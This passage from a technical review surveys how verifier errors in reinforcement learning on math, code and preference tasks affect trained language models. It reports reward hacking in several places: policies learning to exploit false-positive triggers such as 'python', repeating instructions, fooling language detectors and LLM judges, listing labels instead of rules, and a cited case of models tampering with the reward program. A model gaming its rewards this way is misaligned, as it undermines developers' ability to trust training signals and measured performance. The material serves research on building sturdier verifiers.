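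Strong models can improve under random rewards because they are already likely to answer correctly, according to another study cited by Gupta and Joshi. The study calculates that the bias from clipping is too small for the model to learn from. It also finds gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. Contamination of Qwen's training data cannot explain those gains.

Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. More than one explanation could be right. Contamination explains the difference between MATH-500 and AIME 2025 well, but it doesn't explain gains in other model families well.

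These results do not mean that verifiers are unnecessary. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, random rewards added only 0.6 points, and Lv and colleagues' policy did not learn when half of the questions had reversed rewards. But an improvement on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a policy learned anything from a noisy verifier, especially if the policy is a Qwen model. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. They recommend comparing against a run with random rewards, testing more than one family of models, and using benchmarks published after the models were trained.

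## Which verifier errors stop or reverse learning?

The most damaging verifier errors are false positives that the policy can learn to trigger. They can stop or reverse learning even if they are rare at first. Wrong answer keys also lower the final score, while false negatives and random errors mostly slow learning.

### An arithmetic task with inserted errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) started with a perfect verifier and corrupted it in controlled ways. They trained two models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, a task where a program can check answers exactly. Training ran for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 questions per step and four responses to each.

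Some of the corrupted verifiers made random errors. Others rejected right answers in a common equation format, accepted answers that were close to correct, or accepted any response that contained a particular word. The table shows how often the trained models answered new questions correctly in one attempt.

| Verifier's errors | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
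| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The researchers call the three outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and false negatives caused delay, in which the policy learned more slowly but ended near the score it would reach with a perfect verifier. The delay can outlast a fixed training run. OLMo was still 13.5 points behind at the end of training when the verifier randomly rejected half of its right answers. Accepting near misses or "Certainly" caused a plateau, and accepting "python" caused a collapse. Repeating the main experiments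 with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model gave the same pattern.

When the verifier accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every response then got the same reward, so learning stalled.

### Why "python" did more harm than "Certainly"

When "Certainly" earned a reward, the policy started its response with the word and then usually did the sum correctly. When the rewarded word was "python", it wrote Python code and made up the output, giving −33.054 instead of 79.637 for the sum above.

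Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of the responses that contain it, calculated with the true verifier. Among the four answers to 17 × 24, the right one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If the right answer and one wrong answer contain "Certainly", that trigger's conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58) / 2, or about +0.58. If only wrong answers contain "python", that trigger's conditional advantage is −0.58.

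The researchers then used about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, training a separate copy of OLMo for each. Every phrase appeared in 5–15% of the starting model's responses. These are four of the results:

| Phrase that earned a reward | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
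| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage becomes more common as the policy improves, until the verifier accepts nearly everything and learning stalls. A rare phrase with a negative conditional advantage tends to disappear, because the policy earns more reward from right answers that lack it. If such a phrase is common at the start, training can reinforce it before right answers become common. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" learned to repeat its instructions, which contained those words, without answering the question.

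### Why the starting error rate did not predict the result

The phrase "reason step by" initially gave the verifier a false positive rate of roughly 13%, so its Youden's J was about 0.87. Random errors at that rate would barely slow learning, but the policy collapsed. Another verifier rejected every right answer written in English. Its J was near zero, but this only delayed learning. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words, so right answers could earn rewards again. A policy can't escape false negatives this way if the verifier rejects every answer to a whole class of questions.

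A verifier with a lower error rate could still produce a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward by accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer. The policies did worse, especially OLMo, probably because they learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

The same error can be harmless to a different policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it never received the mistaken reward for that word.

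For a given trigger, however, the error rate mattered. When the verifier rewarded wrong answers containing "python" 80% of the time instead of always, learning was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the word and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. A likely reason is that right answers then received a higher average reward than wrong answers containing "python". When the trigger always worked, both received the same reward.

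### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key causes the same errors every time a question comes up, even if the checker works perfectly. If the key lists 398 as the answer to 17 × 24, the checker rejects every response of 408 (a false negative) and accepts every response of 398 (a false positive). J is then negative for that question whenever the policy sometimes answers 398, although the average J over all questions may be high.

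The earlier *Spurious Rewards* experiments, which suggested that wrong answer keys do little harm, included some correct answers by mistake. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on supposedly 100% wrong answers came within 5% of the MATH-500 accuracy it reached with correct ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) inspected 20 of these "wrong" answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key. In other cases, the checker had failed to match equivalent expressions.

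Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to each problem, compared them with the supposedly wrong ones, and removed 16.4% of the data. If that were the true share of right answers, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more right answers only about 1% of the time. The cleaning may therefore have missed some right answers, although they found no mistakes by the AI judge in a final check of 100 examples.

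Training on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong answer keys, gave scores 8–10% lower than training on clean data. The resulting policy did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With several attempts at each problem, it also solved fewer problems than it had before training. The average drop in score relative to clean data grew from 1.5% when 10% of keys were wrong to 9.8% when all were.

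These keys were easy to learn from because they were the model's own mistakes, so the policy was rewarded for answers it was already inclined to give. It received 149% more reward on average than with clean data. Random numbers used as keys did even more harm, leaving accuracy 6.7–27.8% below that of the untrained model.

Zhu and Kang studied real human errors in Text2SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query. They found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 examples (62%) from BIRD, a widely used dataset. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7–12.1% lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. These losses are serious but far smaller than the collapse caused by "python".

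Zhu and Kang trained models with five alternatives to standard GRPO on math data in which half of the answer keys were wrong. All five remained 3.1–7.3% behind standard GRPO trained on clean data. One of the five was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which was given the true error rates. That correction assumes the same error rates for every question, but a wrong key affects only its own question.

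### Checkers that reject right answers

Rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers in mathematics, but they reject many right ones. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined about 226,000 responses that a popular checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were right. The checker often rejected right answers because they contained words, were spaced differently, or used different notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. The researchers counted a response as right only if two language models agreed that it was, and they reviewed 200 of these cases themselves and found only one mistake. The 38.5% figure is not the false negative rate, which also depends on how many right answers the checker accepted.

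These errors wasted many training questions. Early in training, the checker marked every response wrong on 50% of questions, while the language models did so on only 35%. GRPO learned nothing from the 15% of questions where only the checker rejected every response, even though the policy had solved each of them at least once.

To reduce these errors, Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck answers that the checker had rejected. Using TinyV raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from a benchmark the researchers had built from questions with hard-to-check answers, where the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. The average over the other three rose by only 0.2 points, though it rose by 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The researchers also selected training questions on which the checker had made mistakes, so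 the benefit on ordinary questions may be smaller.

### Unit tests that accept wrong programs

Unit tests tend to make the opposite mistake. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied this with MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 more per task. Zhang trained one copy of a model on 250 tasks with the original tests and another with the extra ones, repeating each experiment five times.

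The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but on new tasks the two versions differed by only 0.20 points (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). False positives did not become more common during training, even when Zhang trained two other models for 800 steps instead of 400.

These false positives are systematic, since the same wrong program passes every time, but the policies did not learn to exploit them. One reason may be that a bug that goes undetected by one task's tests rarely helps with another task. Also, when right and wrong programs for the same task both pass, they get the same reward, so the update does not favour the wrong ones. Only 12–14% of groups with any passing program had no right one, as judged by the extra tests. The extra tests are also imperfect, and in the main experiment Zhang could confirm that only 47.6% of the supposed false positives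 were wrong.

The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger policy might find a shortcut that works across tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe such a shortcut in logic puzzles where the task is to find a general rule. The checker tested only whether an answer assigned the right label to each example, so policies learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule. One model did this on up to 74% of hard puzzles.

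### A more accurate verifier that trained a worse policy

A language model verifier can recover correct answers that rules reject, but it can also introduce new errors for the policy to exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested this by adding a 1.5-billion-parameter model to a rule-based checker. The model rechecked only the answers the rules had rejected. They tried an off-the-shelf model and a version they had fine-tuned to verify answers.

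| Second verifier | Share of accepted answers that were right | Share of right answers accepted | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 |
| Off-the-shelf model | 68% | 49% | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuned model | 73% | 62% | 55.6 |

The middle columns average four datasets and cover only answers the rules had rejected. The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate by both measures, but training with it produced a worse policy. During training, the policy learned to produce patterns that this verifier accepted whether or not the answer was right, and the verifier came to give it more reward than GPT-4o would have. The table gives each policy's best score, so it doesn't show how far the score fell as exploitation continued.

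Some language-model judges accept empty or meaningless answers. Testing a judge on ordinary responses may not reveal this weakness, because the policy has not yet learned to exploit it. Huang and colleagues found that verifiers that give only a verdict were much harder to fool than those that write out their reasoning. A policy trained with a verdict-only verifier showed no sign of exploiting it.

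A more accurate verifier may also bring little benefit even if the policy doesn't exploit it. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Accuracy can still help rule out very poor judges. In another study they cite, judges with at most 81% accuracy made the policy worse than before training, while those with at least 92% accuracy improved it.

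### Does the structure of errors matter more than their rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the structure of verifier errors matters more than how often they occur. The results of Egashira and colleagues support this, since a verifier with a starting J of about 0.87 caused a collapse and one with a J near zero did not.

But the claim that exploitable errors do more harm than others is partly true by definition, because they are the errors that the policy can learn to trigger. Developers also can't use the definition to identify these errors in advance. Conditional advantage and initial frequency are more useful for prediction, but measuring them requires a true verifier and a known trigger. Gupta and Joshi suggest that the damage follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency, but this does not fit the four phrases in the table above. The product is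 larger for "to the result" than for "reason step by", yet only the latter caused a collapse.

The harm from a given kind of error also depends heavily on how often it occurs. More wrong keys did more harm in Zhu and Kang's experiments, and rewarding "python" 50% of the time instead of 100% almost eliminated the damage.

The evidence is also narrow. The training studies relied almost entirely on Qwen models and mostly used mathematical tasks. Few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and several important results each come from a single run. Model families can respond very differently. In one study, six models first learned from examples, 1.2% of which involved cheating. Two of them, both Qwen models, then began to cheat extensively during reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B cheated little or not at all. Yet Llama collapsed under random errors that a Qwen model tolerated, so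 results from Qwen could overstate or understate the danger for other models.

### Errors that change as the policy improves

A verifier's error rates can change during training because the policy's responses change. Exploitable false positives become more common, as in the arithmetic experiments, and false negatives become rarer if the policy learns to avoid the formats that trigger them.

A verifier's error rate can also change without the model exploiting it. Huang and colleagues found that a rule-based checker accepted 92% of correct answers from models that reason at length, and a larger share from weaker models. They attribute this to stronger models solving problems with complicated answers, which the rules handle badly. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers whose false positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model it judged became stronger.

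Both findings come from comparing different models, not from following one policy through training. Zhang followed policies through training and found no increase in false positives. Gupta and Joshi therefore only hypothesize that verifiers with reference answers become less reliable during training. They recommend measuring false positives and false negatives separately on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training.

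### Repairs tested during training

Researchers have tested several repairs in reinforcement learning, mostly against one kind of error each.

| Repair | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A small model reconsiders rejected answers | False negatives from rules | Average scores rose by 2.3–2.8 points, with 6–26% more training time |
| Correct the answer keys | Human errors in Text2SQL | Training on corrected keys avoided a loss of 5.7–12.1% |
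| Replace the unit tests with a larger set | Wrong programs that pass | Training rewards were no longer inflated, but accuracy on new tasks barely changed |
| Retrain the judge on bad responses it accepts | Exploitable false positives | Prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge |
| Also test the answer on an equivalent puzzle | Listing labels instead of finding a rule | Training reward stayed close to true reward |
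| Reduce the advantage of responses whose internal activations resemble cheating | Tampering with the program that gives the reward | Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% of responses |

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Even the successful defences were incomplete. Researchers who searched for new weaknesses in the retrained judges found inputs that still produced false positive rates of 9–31%. The policy that cheated less still solved only 12.0% of programming problems, up from 1.2%.

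## Can a little trusted feedback correct a lot of cheap feedback?

A small number of trusted labels can undo much of the harm that cheap feedback does, but only if developers use them where the cheap feedback misleads the policy most. In one experiment on mathematics, adding correct answers for a random fifth of the questions barely helped, while choosing the questions carefully brought results much closer to those of training with correct answers to every question.

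### A policy that marks its own work

The cheapest feedback comes from the policy itself. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) trained models on test questions without an answer key. The policy wrote 64 answers to each question, and the most common one served as the key. Answers that matched it earned a reward of 1, and the rest earned 0.

| Policy and test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
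| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA (science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 48.6% | 63.7% |

The Qwen model scored only slightly higher on MATH-500 when trained with the true answers to the same questions. It had probably seen some of the problems before, but such contamination is less likely to explain Llama's gains.

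A majority vote is often more accurate than a single answer, because right answers agree while wrong ones tend to differ. The votes can also improve during training. On the AMC competition, a smaller Qwen model's single answers after training were over 20 points more accurate than its majority votes had been at the start.

### Rewards that are 92% accurate

At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer, which served as the answer key, was right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were right. When the key was wrong, the policy's wrong answers varied so much that most still differed from the key and correctly received a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and consider it the main reason the method works on hard questions.

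Rewards can be mostly correct and still train the policy towards a wrong answer. Suppose the policy gives 16 answers to 17 × 24: the wrong answer 398 three times, the right answer 408 once, and 12 other wrong answers once each. If the most common answer is used as the key, only 398 is rewarded. 12 of the 16 rewards are then correct, because the 12 other wrong answers correctly get no reward. But each 398 gets an advantage of +2.08, and every other answer, including 408, gets −0.48. Youden's J for this question is −0.2, because the key rewards 3 of the 15 wrong answers and not the right one, so training moves the policy towards 398.

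Lucky hits therefore cannot teach the policy the right answer to a question whose key is wrong. The gains must come from questions where the majority is right, or from lessons that carry over between questions. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found evidence of the latter. They trained a model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the keys was right, but the model's scores on two other sets of problems had risen. One explanation they cite for early gains is that the policy learns to format its answers correctly.

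### Why the gains turn into losses

Voting rewards whichever answer is already most common. In He and colleagues' idealised account, each step multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/τ), whether or not that answer is right, where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. At τ = 1, if the policy gives that answer 30% of the time, its share rises to 54% after one step, then to 76%, 90% and 96%.

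The calculation assumes that the same answer keeps winning the vote and that the penalty measures drift from the latest policy. A penalty for drift from the starting model would, in theory, stop the majority answer's share from rising above 54%. In a test on four problems, that share started between 7% and 15% and rose to at least 98.5% in 50 steps.

He et al. then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems, grading its answers against either majority votes or the true answers. On three benchmarks, the policy trained on votes at first did at least as well as the one trained on true answers. Later its accuracy fell while its training reward kept rising. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Better settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable ones failed after roughly 1,000 steps.

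Wrong majority answers seem to cause the sharp drop in test scores. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the votes became less accurate before the policy's scores fell. When they left every question with a wrong majority answer out of training, it stayed stable. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer earns a reward and then gets a larger share of the next vote.

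Small training sets are safer. Over 600 steps, He and colleagues found that training never collapsed with 32 or 128 problems but always collapsed with 512 or more. The policy also drifted about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32. The researchers suspect that a policy can memorise answers to a few problems without changing how it approaches others. *TTRL*'s success on small test sets is therefore weak evidence that voting can replace answer keys in large training runs.

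Average scores can also hide what a model loses during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which average first-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose, even though the study counted 21.6% of problems as lost during training and only 0.7% as newly learned.

Trusted labels are useful even if the developer never trains on them. A collapse doesn't show up in the training reward, but checking one reward against a trusted label on each of 100 questions measures reward accuracy to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to notice a fall from 0.80 to 0.48. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have lacked a formal account of when majority votes are reliable, so developers generally have to measure their reliability.

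### Buying answers for a fifth of the questions

Wang and colleagues tested how much a limited number of true answers can help. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and obtained the true answers to 20% of the questions. Most of the methods they compared used majority votes as the answer key for the other 80%.

To see how badly a wrong answer key misleads the policy, they measured the distance between the advantages it produces and those the true answer would produce. Suppose the policy answers 17 × 24 with 408, 398, 398 and 384. The majority vote picks 398, which gives advantages of −1, +1, +1 and −1, while the true answer, 408, gives +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, or 3.55. If the first answer were 418 instead, none would be right, so the true advantages would all be zero and the distance would be only 2.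 Buying the true answer is therefore worth more when the policy has found it but the vote has picked another answer.

A developer cannot calculate this distance before buying the answer. Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, predicts it from features such as the length of the responses and how the votes split. One small classifier estimates whether the majority is right, and another predicts the distance for the doubtful questions. The developer buys answers where the predicted distance is largest, keeps the votes that CARE rates most reliable but gives them less weight, and discards the remaining questions.

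The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

| Source of the answer keys | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Votes, with true answers for a random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Votes, with true answers for the 20% with the largest actual distance | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE, with true answers for 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
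| True answers for all questions | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE closed 55% to 88% of the gap between votes and true answers, and its training remained stable, while training with random selection still collapsed. This comparison overstates the value of targeting, because CARE also discards doubtful questions and the random method does not. Choosing questions by their actual distance, which requires knowing all the answers, did no better than votes alone on the smallest model. But targeting did help, since CARE's results got worse when it chose at random among the doubtful questions.

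A simpler remedy was to discard the votes. Every other selection method, including random selection, did better when the researchers trained only on the bought answers. A developer who can't tell which votes are reliable may therefore do better using none of them.

### Checking the vote with a tool or a proof

A tool can improve a vote even if it is often wrong. In the experiments on tool verification, only 25–39% of the answers that the tool marked correct were right. Gupta and Joshi report that giving those answers extra weight in the vote still beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Counting only those answers made the results worse. If 10% of a policy's answers are right and 30% of the ones marked correct are, the mark raises the odds that an answer is right nearly fourfold. The mark is useful evidence, but too weak to justify ignoring the other answers.

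JURY-RL, a method from 2026, uses a formal proof instead. The system takes the majority answer from the policy's votes, writes it as a formal statement in Lean, and tries to prove it. The answer earns the usual reward only if Lean accepts the proof. According to Gupta and Joshi, JURY-RL's average score across nine benchmarks matched that of training with true answers for three models. For one model, the scores were 35.40 and 35.56.

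About 15% of the answers that the pipeline accepts are still wrong, because the formal statement does not always match the original question. The method also works only for questions that a program can translate into formal mathematics.

On some tasks, the policy can check answers much more easily than it can find them. He and colleagues trained models on the puzzle of finding an arithmetic expression with a given value, and had each model judge its own solutions. Reward accuracy fell around step 200 as the policy tried to exploit its own judgement, but then recovered, and the true reward kept rising. The result depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. A base model improved with only one of two versions of the checking prompt, while an instruction-trained model improved with both.

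Trusted checks may need to be frequent if the policy can exploit errors in the feedback. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, an error-free verifier had to replace the faulty one every two steps to prevent a collapse.

### Sending the right pairs to people

Preference labels can't be checked against known correct answers, so the trusted feedback usually comes from people. Liu and colleagues connect choosing which pairs of responses to label with experimental design, the branch of statistics about choosing which observations to collect. Routing applies this idea by sending some pairs to people and the rest to an AI rater.

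*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024) describes an early method for dividing labeling between humans and AI. The researchers trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform with a given mix of human and AI labels, then chose the mix with the highest predicted performance. The chosen mixes produced better reward models than either human or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. The researchers judged the reward models mainly by benchmark accuracy, which is an uncertain guide to how well a reward model trains a policy.

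The choice of which pairs people label matters. Suppose an AI rater is right on 90% of 8,000 ordinary pairs and 60% of 2,000 difficult ones, while people are right on 80% of both. The developer can afford 2,000 human labels.

| Who labels the pairs | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| AI rater only | 84.0% |
| People only | 80.0% |
| People label a random 2,000 | 83.2% |
| People label the 2,000 difficult pairs | 88.0% |

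Having people label randomly chosen pairs makes the dataset worse, because most of their labels replace better AI labels. Human labels are 20 points more accurate than AI labels on difficult pairs and 10 points less accurate on ordinary ones, so a router improves the dataset if more than a third of the pairs it sends to people are difficult.

### Correcting cheap labels with a trusted sample

Calibration uses a trusted sample to estimate how often cheap labels are wrong, then adjusts all of them accordingly. In 2025, El Mansouri and colleagues applied this to reward models in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that one model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones in the calibration data, so its J (one minus both error rates) was 0.59. The wrong answers in that data were artificial, so the model might accept a larger share of the mistakes that a real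 policy makes.

The same approach works for AI preference labels if the trusted labels come from people. Suppose an AI rater reverses 5% of preferences about politeness and 40% of preferences about facts. Correcting for these reversals multiplies the gap between the labeled preference rate and 50% by 1.1 for politeness and by 5 for facts. The correction is least certain where the rater makes the most errors. If people check 200 pairs of each kind, the 40% estimate has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the correct factor for facts could be anywhere from 3 to 16.

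This kind of calibration makes several assumptions:

- **The sample is representative.** Developers need to choose the checked pairs at random within each group. CARE's classifiers are vulnerable here, because they learn only from the questions for which CARE bought answers.
- **Errors are random within each group.** If the AI rater always misjudges one kind of factual claim, an average error rate for all facts will not correct it.
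- **People are right.** If people are wrong on 20% of pairs and the AI rater on 10%, with independent errors, they will disagree on 26%. A developer who trusted the human labels would think the AI rater was wrong more than twice as often as it is. If people and the AI rater share a bias, the comparison will miss it.
- **The error rates stay the same.** The policy's responses change during training, so developers have to keep collecting new samples.

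### Why a weak judge saves at most half the trusted labels

Trusted labels can also correct an AI judge's estimate of how good a model is. But if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier: LLM as Judge Won't Beat Twice the Data* (2024).

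In a typical correction, the judge marks a very large number of answers and people mark a random sample of them. The developer takes the judge's average mark and adds the average difference between the human marks and the judge's marks on the sample. With the best weighting, each trusted label is worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

ordinary ones, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true marks. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on right and wrong answers:

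| Judge's accuracy | Value of one trusted label |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 1.6 |
| 97% | 3.7 |

An example shows where the limit comes from. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, a judge that is also 90% accurate makes 100 mistakes when grading them. At best, the judge catches every wrong answer and its only mistakes are rejections of right ones, so half of the 200 answers it rejects are right. In that case, each trusted label used with the judge's grades is worth 1.8 trusted labels used alone. This figure approaches 2 as the accuracies of the model and the judge approach 100%. Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in practice were smaller than the limit allows.

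The result concerns measuring a policy's accuracy, including during training. A judge becomes less useful for this once the policy overtakes it. The result does not limit how much a policy can learn from cheap feedback, because training only needs rewards that favour better responses on average. It is therefore consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that their smallest model did as well with 40% of the true answers as with all of them.

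### Choosing a source of feedback

The best way to combine cheap and trusted feedback depends on the mistakes each source makes. Gupta and Joshi report that when rule-based checkers for mathematics accept an answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but they accept only 86–93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept 35–58% of correct answers. Trusted feedback is therefore more useful for checking the answers they reject than the ones they accept. With generative AI judges, it is usually more useful to check the accepted answers.

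When errors are correlated, a developer gains less from collecting more of the same feedback. In one study of rule-based checkers, failures on eight responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53, perhaps partly because some prompts are harder. By the formula for effective votes, eight such responses provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones.

| Source | Cost | Usual direction of error | Correlation of errors | Best available check for |
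|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | High for every judgement, especially from experts | Varies; they often accept persuasive mistakes and favour agreement | Moderate: individual slips are independent, but biases are shared | Taste, what users want, and expert work that no program can check |
| AI raters | Low for every judgement, plus a human sample to test them | Usually accept wrong answers, though some reward models mostly reject right ones | High: nine leading judges were worth about two independent ones | Large numbers of open-ended responses that people can describe in a rubric |
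| Rule checkers | Almost nothing to run, but they need correct answer keys | Usually reject right answers in unexpected formats | High for answers in the same format or with the same wrong key | Mathematics and other questions with one short answer |
| Test suites | Low to run, but thorough tests are expensive to write | Usually accept wrong programs; tests written by a model may reject right ones | High: a bug that the tests miss passes every time | Code whose behaviour the tests can cover |
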